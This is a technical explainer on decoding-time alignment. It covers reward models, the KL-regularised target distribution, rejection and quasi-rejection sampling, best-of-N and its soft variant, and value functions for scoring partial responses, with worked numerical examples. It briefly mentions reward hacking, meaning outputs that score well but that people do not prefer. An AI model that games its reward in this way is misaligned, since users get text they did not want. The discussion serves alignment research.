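# Rejecting and correcting text during decoding to match human preferences

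## How a language model generates text and how preferences are scored

Decoding-time alignment, often called "inference-time alignment", is a family of methods for bringing a language model's output closer to what people prefer without changing the model. A second model scores the text during generation, and the decoder, the program that turns the language model's predictions into text, uses the scores to reject, redraw, reweight or replace parts of it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a better-known method with the same goal. In RLHF, people compare responses, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high scores. Decoding-time methods also use the comparisons and the scoring model, but skip the further training of the language model.

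### Drawing one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a prompt and any text that follows it, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The decoder draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The loop stops at a special end-of-sequence token or at a length limit.

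Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response (the complete answer) and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix, the part of the response that precedes token $t$. The base model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, is the language model whose weights stay fixed. Its probability for a whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities, a factorisation that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls autoregressive because each prediction depends on the tokens before it:

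$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Nothing in this loop revises an earlier token. An unlucky draw in the first sentence becomes part of the input for every later one.

Decoders have some standard ways to adjust the next-token distribution before sampling from it. One is to divide every logit by a temperature, $T$, before the softmax. A value below 1 concentrates probability on the most probable tokens, and a value above 1 spreads it out. Top-k truncation keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both truncation methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

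*The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Working these through the softmax at three temperatures, and truncating afterwards, gives:

| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Top-k keeps (k = 2) | Top-p keeps (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | A, B | A, B |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 | A, B | A, B, C |
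| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 | A, B | all four |

Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so top-k keeps the same ones at every temperature. The top-p set grows as the probabilities flatten, so a value of $p$ that works well at one temperature may work badly at another, as *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) points out. This adaptivity is also why people use top-p. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, a fixed $k$ can admit gibberish when the distribution has a sharp peak and can cut off reasonable alternatives when it is flat. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that top-p has largely replaced top-k in practice and is usually applied after temperature scaling.

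These settings determine what a preference filter can choose from. Once truncation has set a token's probability to zero, the filter cannot select that token, however high its score. When a decoder truncates, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is effectively the truncated distribution.

### Training a reward model from comparisons

Truncation removes improbable text, but rude, evasive or false text can still be probable. To follow people's preferences, a decoder therefore needs another source of information, usually a reward model. This model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$, which is higher for responses that people are expected to prefer.

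The training data are pairs. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

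Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the person in fact made. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

A reward model's loss on a pair is 0.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. The pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly therefore change its weights the most.

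Because the loss contains only differences between rewards, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, as Lambert notes. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, since people compare responses to one prompt at a time. A score of 3 may therefore mean an excellent response to one prompt and a mediocre response to another. This can cause problems when a decoder accepts anything above a fixed score, but not when it compares candidates for the same prompt.

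Reward models normally learn from complete responses. Lambert describes the usual design as a language model with a small added output layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response into one number. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore write the per-token reward as zero everywhere except at the end-of-sequence token, where it equals $r(x, y)$. A decoder can still use the reward model to score a partial response, but training gave that score no particular meaning.

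Process reward models are a partial exception. Developers train them on labels for the intermediate steps of reasoning, so they have a defined output at the end of each step. However, a single verdict on two finished answers doesn't provide those labels.

### The target distribution

Suppose the reward model were perfectly reliable. The decoder could then look for the single response with the highest reward and always return it. In practice a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's judgement, and a search that pushes its score as high as possible can end in reward hacking, meaning text that scores well and that people do not in fact prefer. RLHF guards against this by rewarding high scores and charging for distance from the base model. For each prompt it looks for the distribution over responses $\pi$ that maximises

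$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from $\pi$. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

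It is zero when the two are identical and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the base model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the base model.

This problem has an exact solution, the target distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

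The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert gives the full derivation. Its main step is to solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$, which makes the divergence zero.

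Wang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between reward and divergence from the base model with a two-response example. Asked a political question, a base model gives a left-leaning answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user prefers the neutral answer, which has a reward of 2, while the left-leaning answer has a reward of 1. At $\beta = 1$, the target distribution puts about 0.77 on the left-leaning answer and 0.23 on the neutral one. This gives an objective value of about 1.16, compared with 1.10 for the unchanged base model. Always giving the neutral answer would raise the expected reward to 2, but the divergence would be $\log 10$, about 2.30, so the objective value would be about −0.30.

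In the same example, lowering $\beta$ from 2 to 0.5 to 0.25 raises the neutral answer's probability from 0.15 to 0.45 to 0.86. As $\beta$ grows, the target approaches the base model, and as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-reward response the base model can produce. People call $\beta$ a temperature because it divides the reward inside an exponential, just as $T$ divides the logits, but $T$ is a separate setting that acts on single tokens and does not take preferences into account.

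Wang and colleagues criticise the target in this example because it keeps much of the base model's bias, so a user who wants neutrality still gets the slanted answer about three times in four. They propose optimising an exaggerated reward. Replacing the rewards of 1 and 2 with 0 and 3 raises the neutral answer's probability to 0.69. (With only two responses, this is the same as dividing $\beta$ by three. Their full method sets a separate threshold for each prompt.) They also warn that too much exaggeration brings reward hacking back. Because the target multiplies the base model's probabilities, a response with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability in the target, whatever its reward. A response that is a thousand times less likely than its rival under the base model needs a reward about $6.9\beta$ higher to become equally likely.

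### Why nobody can sample from it directly

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens, and the reward model would have to score each one. Sampling from the base model doesn't require this sum, because the model generates one token at a time and each step sums only over the vocabulary.

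Sampling from the target one token at a time doesn't avoid the sum either. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues explain in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) that computing the correct next-token probabilities requires summing over all the tokens that might follow. For each candidate token, the decoder would need the value function, which here is the expectation of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the base model's possible completions. Nobody can compute this expectation exactly for a real model.

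Comparing two given responses is easy, however. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2 \mid x)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

A decoder can therefore draw candidates from the base model and use rewards to correct for the difference between the base model and the target. The quality of the correction depends on how many candidates the decoder draws and how well it scores them.

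### What a decoder can do with a low score

Say a user asks how to get a refund for a cancelled flight, and the response so far is a polite opening sentence. The base model continues with "You should have read the terms", and the reward model gives the resulting text a low score.

The decoder can discard the sentence and draw another from the same point. It may discard a single token, a segment (a run of consecutive tokens that the decoder accepts or rejects together) or the whole response. Best-of-N is the simplest version for whole responses. It generates $N$ complete responses and returns the one with the highest reward.

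It can also act before the draw, by reweighting. Chittepu and colleagues write the general rule as

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\big(w\, r(x, y_{\le t})\big)$$

where $y_{\le t}$ is the prefix with the candidate token added and $w$ sets the strength. Suppose that after "You" the base model finds "should" twice as likely as "can", and that "can" scores higher by 1. At $w = 1$ the rule multiplies the odds of "can" by about 2.7, which makes it the likelier of the two. "Should" remains possible. The rule looks like the target distribution cut down to one token, but it puts a score for the unfinished text where the value function ought to be, so in general the finished responses don't follow $\pi^*$.

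Sometimes the error is in an earlier sentence, such as one wrongly saying that the ticket was non-refundable. Redrawing only the latest sentence would leave that mistake in place. The decoder can instead delete the text it had accepted from the error onward and generate that part again. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews one such method, RAIN, in which the language model evaluates its own text.

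Finally, the decoder can replace the text by keeping the polite opening and having another model that writes more politely produce the next sentence. Pan and colleagues list the Nudging method, which pairs a large base model with a much smaller model that has already had alignment training.

### Why filter at generation time

"Rejection sampling" also refers to a training method in which developers generate many responses, keep those with the highest reward, and fine-tune the model on them. Filtering at generation time instead selects the text the user receives and does not change the model's weights.

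Rejecting or correcting text during decoding is attractive largely because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning is expensive, and Chittepu and colleagues point out that developers may have to repeat it for each application, group of users and change in safety requirements. Pan and colleagues add that it can overwrite things the model had learned. A decoder can switch reward models or change $\beta$ between requests. Wang and colleagues regard this as the natural way to serve individual users, since training a separate model for each of them is generally infeasible.

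Decoding-time methods don't retrain the base model, but someone still has to collect comparisons and train the reward model, and some methods train another model to score prefixes. Owners of proprietary models often keep the weights closed, which prevents outside users from doing ordinary fine-tuning. These users can still choose among finished responses, which requires only the text, but they may not be able to reweight tokens during decoding, because that requires the model's next-token probabilities.

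The convenience of generation-time methods does not guarantee better output. Chittepu and colleagues compared several of these methods with fine-tuned models on helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-N did best among the generation-time methods and came close to matching the fine-tuned models.

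## Rejecting whole responses

The most direct way to use a reward model during decoding is to wait for a complete response, score it, and either return it or throw it away. If the decoder makes that choice at random with the right probability, the responses it returns follow the target distribution exactly, although it never computes $Z(x)$. This is rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. The decoder repeats three steps:

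1. Draw a complete response $y$ from the base model.
2. Score it and compute the acceptance probability $a(y) = \exp\big((r(x,y) - r_{\max})/\beta\big)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward of any response the base model can produce.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below $a(y)$, return $y$. Otherwise discard $y$ and go back to step 1.

The highest-reward response always passes. A response whose reward is lower by $\beta$ passes 37% of the time, and one lower by $3\beta$ passes 5%.

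### Why the accepted responses follow the target

On any one attempt, the probability that the decoder draws a particular response $y$ and also accepts it is

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

Summing this over all responses gives the probability that an attempt succeeds, $Z(x)\exp(-r_{\max}/\beta)$. Dividing each response's probability by this sum gives the distribution of accepted responses. The factor $\exp(-r_{\max}/\beta)$ cancels, leaving $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, the target distribution.

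The same success probability determines the cost. The attempts are independent, so the average number of draws is one divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{draws}] = \frac{\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]} = \max_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second equality holds because $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{base}}$ equals $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$, which is largest where the reward is largest. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, call this maximum the sequence-level coverage coefficient. A large coefficient means poor coverage, because the target gives some response far more probability than the base model does, and the decoder has to keep sampling until the base model produces it.

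*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) states the same acceptance rule but gives the expected number of rejections as $\max_y \exp(r/\beta)$, without dividing by the base model's average of $\exp(r/\beta)$. This can't be right in general, because adding 1 to every reward would change that figure without changing any acceptance probability.

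### An example with four responses

Suppose the base model can give only four responses to a prompt, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. At $\beta = 1$ the decoder accepts them with probabilities 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1. An accepted response is A with probability 0.146, B with 0.238, C with 0.323 and D with 0.293. The decoder accepts 17% of draws overall, so it needs 5.9 draws on average to return a response. About one request in 40 needs more than 20 draws.

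A stricter target requires more draws. At $\beta = 0.5$ the average is 13.0, and D's share rises to 0.65. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the decoder accepts almost nothing but D. The base model produces D once in 20 attempts, so the average approaches 20 draws.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) also measures a method's efficiency by the number of responses it draws and scores. It distinguishes the maximum of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{base}}$ from an average-case coefficient, the mean of that ratio over responses drawn from the target. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the maximum is 5.9 and the average is 2.6. A single improbable response with a high reward can raise the maximum while barely changing the average, and the number of responses that exact rejection sampling draws depends on the maximum.

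### When nobody knows the highest reward

The algorithm needs $r_{\max}$, the highest reward any response can get, which nobody knows for a real model. Finding it would require searching every possible response, and the Bradley-Terry loss used to train the reward model does not bound the scores from above.

One option is to use a cap $c$ that is certainly above $r_{\max}$. The output still follows the target, but the average number of draws grows by a factor of $\exp\big((c - r_{\max})/\beta\big)$. In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, a cap of 5 raises the average from 5.9 draws to 43.

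Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, let the cap be a guess. In terms of rewards, their quasi-rejection sampling accepts a response with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - c}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

If some rewards exceed $c$, the decoder always accepts those responses. The output then follows the target distribution for the clipped reward $\min(r, c)$. With a cap of 2 in the example, C and D are always accepted, so they appear in the base model's ratio of three to one, although they are nearly equally likely under the true target. D's share falls from 0.29 to 0.13, and the average number of draws falls from 5.9 to 2.6.

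Li and colleagues write that replacing the maximum with a constant preserves accurate sampling from the target. Eikema and colleagues show that this holds only when the constant is at least as high as the true maximum. With a lower cap, they show that the total variation distance from the target is at most the target's probability of a response above the cap. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses. In the example, the bound is 0.29 and the actual distance is 0.16.

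In a toy test, the target was a Poisson distribution with mean 11, and the candidates came from one with mean 10. The ratio of target probability to candidate probability grows without limit, so exact rejection sampling is impossible. Quasi-rejection sampling still brought the total variation distance from the target below 0.0001 while accepting a quarter of the draws.

The same draws can also be used to estimate the acceptance rate and the distance from the target, which helps in choosing a cap. But these estimates can't account for a high-reward response that was never drawn. In the four-response example, 20 draws miss D about 36% of the time.

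A low acceptance rate can also mean that the candidates come from a poorly chosen source. Eikema and colleagues wanted GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write only texts containing the word "Wikileaks". They drew candidates from the model after prompts such as "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:", and also from a fine-tuned model. They changed the acceptance rule to divide by each candidate's probability under the source it came from. The coverage coefficient then compares the target distribution with that source instead of with the base model, so a good prompt can reduce the number of candidates needed per accepted text without changing the target.

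The arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards doesn't affect exact rejection sampling, because $r_{\max}$ shifts with it, but it does affect sampling with a fixed cap. If the cap is far above every reward a prompt's responses can get, the decoder rejects nearly everything. If the cap is below all those rewards, the decoder always returns the first draw.

As $\beta$ shrinks to zero with the cap held fixed, quasi-rejection becomes a hard cutoff that accepts the first response to reach the cap. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call this "rewind-and-repeat". If a response from the base model reaches the cutoff with probability $w$, the decoder needs $1/w$ draws on average, and its KL divergence from the base model is $\log(1/w)$. In the example, a cutoff at reward 2 gives $w = 0.2$, so the decoder needs 5 draws on average.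 It returns C with probability 3/4 and D with probability 1/4.

### Best-of-N: fixing the number of draws

All of these procedures take an unpredictable amount of computation, and some requests need many times the average. Best-of-N instead draws a fixed number of responses, $N$. The draws don't depend on one another, so a server can run them in parallel.

The best of $N$ candidates has a reward no higher than some level only if all $N$ do. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a response from the base model has a reward no higher than $y$'s, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that its reward is strictly lower. If no two responses have the same reward, Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N returns $y$ with probability $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$. For B in the example with $N = 4$, this is $0.8^4 - 0.5^4$, or about 0.35.

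| Method | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL divergence from base | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact, β = 1 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.76 | 0.53 | 5.9 |
| Exact, β = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 2.55 | 1.65 | 13.0 |
| Quasi-rejection, β = 1, cap 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 1.48 | 0.32 | 2.6 |
| Hard cutoff at 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.61 | 5 |
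| Best-of-4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 4 |

Best-of-4 comes close to the exact target at $\beta = 1$ in both reward and divergence, with fewer draws. The hard cutoff moves about as far from the base model as the exact target at $\beta = 0.5$. Its reward is lower, 2.25 against 2.55, but it needs 5 draws rather than the 13 needed for exact sampling. Beirami and colleagues similarly find that, in general, best-of-N gives more improvement than a hard cutoff for a given divergence, while the cutoff raises reward more for a given amount of computation.

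Best-of-N has no $\beta$ and depends only on the order of the rewards. If D's reward were 300 instead of 3, best-of-4 would return it just as often, but the target at $\beta = 1$ would put nearly all its probability on D. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) treats best-of-N and the target as two ways of multiplying the base model's probabilities by a non-decreasing function of the reward. The function is exponential for the target and $N u^{N-1}$ for best-of-N, where $u$ is the response's rank, the fraction of the base model's responses that score no higher. The best-of-N formula assumes that rewards are continuous, with no ties.

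That function also yields the usual formula for how far best-of-N moves from the base model. The divergence is the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ over returned responses, or $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The highest of $N$ uniformly distributed ranks has an average logarithm of $-1/N$, so

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives 0.64 for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 5.91 for 1,000, so the divergence stays moderate even when $N$ is large. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers used as an exact result, is only an upper bound when the set of possible responses is finite, as it is for a language model with a length limit. In the example, the true figure for best-of-4 is 0.57.

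The gap comes from repeated candidates, because a second copy of a response adds no new option. Best-of-N therefore shifts the output distribution less than the formula predicts. The bound is nearly exact when $N^2$ times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, since repeats are then rare. When $N$ times the probability of the highest-reward response is far above 1, the gap keeps growing with $N$, without limit. With two equally likely responses, for instance, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, however large $N$ is.

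Beirami and colleagues also tested the formula on Gemma 9B, a Google model, with prompts from a set of instructions. For prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula noticeably overestimated the distance from the base model with only about 20 candidates. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore make best-of-N look further from the base model than it is.

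### Soft best-of-N

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that best-of-N with a finite number of candidates need not approximate the target distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a small change that brings it closer. The decoder still draws $N$ candidates, but picks among them at random, choosing candidate $i$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp(r_i/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(r_j/\beta)}$$

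As $\beta$ approaches zero, the decoder becomes ordinary best-of-N. As $\beta$ grows, it returns a random candidate, which is equivalent to sampling once from the base model. For a fixed $\beta$, the divergence between the target and output distributions shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The decoder doesn't need $r_{\max}$ and draws a fixed number of candidates, but this introduces a small error.

The size of the divergence depends heavily on $\beta$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper bounds it by $\sinh^2(1/(2\beta))/N$. With 16 candidates, this bound is about 0.09 at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same bound requires about 64,000 candidates. A more general form of the bound works out to $\log(1 + (C-1)/N)$, where $C$ is the average-case coverage coefficient of Huang and colleagues. Soft best-of-N can therefore keep the divergence small even when a few responses have extreme ratios,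 as long as they contribute little to the average.

### Why long responses can be so expensive

The ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the base model is the product of the ratios for each token. If the target gives each of a response's $H$ tokens twice the probability that the base model does, the ratio for the whole response is $2^H$. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that the sequence-level coefficient can therefore be this large even when no single token has a ratio above 2. That means about 1,000 draws for 10 tokens and about a million for 20.

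One of their examples has a milder ratio. The base model writes a string of zeros and ones with equal probability, and the target multiplies a string's probability by $e$ for every one it contains. Under the target, each token is a one with probability 0.73, so the ratio per token is only 1.46. For a string of 100 tokens, the coefficient is still about $3 \times 10^{16}$. A decoder that used the exact value function to accept or reject each token separately would need about 146 token draws in total. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) likewise states that, given exact values for every prefix, sampling from the target can be done in time proportional to length. Those values are unavailable for a real model, so this saving is a best case.

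Long responses do not always take this much computation. If all the rewards lie within a range $R$, the coefficient can't exceed $\exp(R/\beta)$, whatever the length. The coefficient can grow exponentially with length only if the reward accumulates along the response, $\beta$ shrinks as responses get longer, or every token can break a strict condition. It may well stay manageable when the preference is for a polite tone, but it may not when a common word is banned over several pages. Even bounded rewards can allow a large coefficient, up to about 22,000 for a range of 10 at $\beta = 1$.

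Best-of-N has the same problem. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* considers a simplified case where symbols are independent and a sequence's reward is the average of its symbols' rewards. In a long sequence, good and bad symbols mostly cancel out, so nearly every candidate scores close to the mean and choosing among $N$ of them gains little. Choosing each symbol separately works much better.

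Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, consider a uniform limit on the ratio unlikely for the long texts that current models write, unless rewards are binary (right or wrong). They instead measure coverage by a tail probability, the chance that a response drawn from the target has a ratio of at least $M$. Nearly the same quantity bounds the error of quasi-rejection sampling with a cap corresponding to $M$. Sampling long responses approximately can therefore take little compute even when the maximum ratio is enormous, provided the target rarely produces the responses with very high ratios.

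### Learning where to set the cap

A single cap has to cover every situation, including those where no continuation can come near it. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a learned one. The method applies to models that generate in several steps, and rejects at each step instead of waiting for the finished output. It uses a trained estimate $\hat v$ of the logarithm of the value function. Exact rejection at each step would accept a proposed next state with probability $\exp(\hat v - B)$, where $B$ is a global upper bound on $\hat v$. With $T$ steps, the average number of proposals is only guaranteed to stay below $e^{2B}T$.

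Madhow and colleagues train a function, the baseline, to predict from the current state how high $\hat v$ is likely to go at the next step. The sampler then accepts with probability $\min(1, \exp(\hat v - \text{baseline}))$, which is quasi-rejection with a cap that varies from state to state. The cap is low in unpromising states, so the sampler doesn't keep rejecting proposals for falling short of a value they will probably never reach. The user chooses $\delta$, which limits how often a proposal's $\hat v$ may exceed the baseline. With a higher $\delta$, sampling takes less compute but is less accurate. "Chernoff" refers to the probability inequality that sets the baseline's height for a given $\delta$.

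In their main numerical test, the model generates points in a plane instead of text. The points form two clusters, one with 5% of the points and the other with 95%. The reward is 1 in a region at the far edge of the small cluster and 0 elsewhere, and the unguided model reaches that region about once in 1,000 samples. Rejection with learned baselines used 5.5 times the computation of unguided sampling, while rejection with the global bound used 69 times, and their samples matched closely. Best-of-N needed about seven times as many model queries as learned baselines for comparable rewards. Both rejection methods missed the true target somewhat because $\hat v$ was inaccurate. Generating three outputs with the learned baselines and keeping the best brought the result close to the target.

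Madhow and colleagues also tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The prompt asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C, and the reward was a third of a point for each correct initial. With $\beta = 0.1$, learned baselines reached an average reward of 0.917 using 1.59 times the unguided computation. Rejection with the global bound reached 0.923 using 12.60 times, and best-of-2 reached 0.893. At $\beta = 0.5$ the saving was much smaller, with learned baselines using 1.16 times the unguided computation and the global bound using 1.56 times. The test used a single prompt and a mechanical check, so it doesn't establish how much computation learned baselines would save in an ordinary left-to-right chat model with a reward model trained on human preferences.

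## Scoring an unfinished response

Rejection sampling and best-of-N score complete responses, which are the kind of text that reward models are trained on. A decoder that acts earlier has only a prefix to score, and that score is useful only if it predicts how good the complete response is likely to be.

### The value of a prefix

The value function, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the base model's completions of a prefix $y_{\le t}$, gives the exact answer:

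$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

For a complete response, $V$ is simply $\exp(r/\beta)$. For an empty prefix, it is $Z(x)$.

To find the probability that the target distribution gives to a prefix, add up the target probabilities of all the responses that begin with it. Each of them contains the factor $\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)$, and the remaining factors add up to $V$:

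$$\pi^*(y_{\le t} \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)\, V(x, y_{\le t})}{Z(x)}$$

Dividing this by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter gives the next-token probability:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{V(x, y_{\le t})}{V(x, y_{<t})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the decoder only has to multiply each token's base probability by the value of the prefix it would create. This rule is exact, so a decoder with access to $V$ could sample from the target one token at a time without discarding anything. The rule also holds for whole sentences in place of tokens.

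### A higher score with a lower value

Suppose the base model is equally likely to begin its answer to the question about the cancelled flight with a sympathetic opening ("I'm so sorry to hear that!") or a blunt one ("That depends on who cancelled."). After the sympathetic opening, it writes a vague answer with a reward of 1 90% of the time and a useful answer with a reward of 2 the other 10%. After the blunt opening, it explains the refund rules fully 30% of the time, for a reward of 3, and writes a muddled answer with a reward of 0 the other 70%. When a reward model scores only the openings, it gives the sympathetic one 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5.

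| Opening | Score of the opening alone | Average final reward | V at β = 1 | Probability under the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 1.5 | 1.1 | 3.19 | 0.32 |
| Blunt | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6.73 | 0.68 |

The sympathetic opening has the higher score but less than half the value. A decoder that used $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$ in place of $V$ would choose it 73% of the time instead of 32%.

The sympathetic opening also has the higher average final reward. The blunt one is more valuable because $V$ averages exponentials, which gives a lot of weight to its 30% chance of an excellent answer. When rewards vary little compared with $\beta$,

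$$\beta \log V \approx \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\text{Var}(r)}{2\beta}$$

where the mean and variance are over the base model's completions. Ranking prefixes by average final reward therefore undervalues those with uncertain outcomes, especially when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 10$ the effect is too weak to matter here, and the sympathetic opening has a slightly higher value.

### Using an ordinary reward model

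The simplest substitute for $V$ is a reward model trained on complete responses, which requires no new training. ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search), a 2024 method that reweights the next token, applies such a model to the prefix plus each candidate token.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and still give any scores to unfinished ones. For example, it could score every unfinished response as zero and give the correct reward only at the last token. A decoder that used this model would behave exactly like the base model until the final token.

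The theorem describes what training allows, which may differ from what usually happens. A real reward model will probably give a rude sentence a low score whether or not more text follows. But nothing guarantees this, and the scores may become less reliable as the text moves away from what the model saw in training. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) reports that ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses got longer.

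A decoder can also complete the response in several ways after each candidate token and score the completions. Averaging $\exp(r/\beta)$ over enough completions by the base model would estimate $V$ directly, but the decoder would have to repeat this at every token. Xu and colleagues tested Transfer-Q, a method of this kind, with 10 candidates per token. To save time, they extended each candidate by only 20 tokens, so the reward model was often still scoring unfinished text. Generating 128 tokens still took 131 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for ARGS.

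### Training on partial responses

Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on prefixes. They take pairs of responses from an ordinary preference dataset, cut the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ to the same length $i$, and keep the original label:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{c,\le i}) - r(x, y_{r,\le i})\big)$$

Annotators don't have to judge unfinished text, which Rashid and colleagues acknowledge would be hard. But the labels are noisy, because a rejected response may have had the better first sentence.

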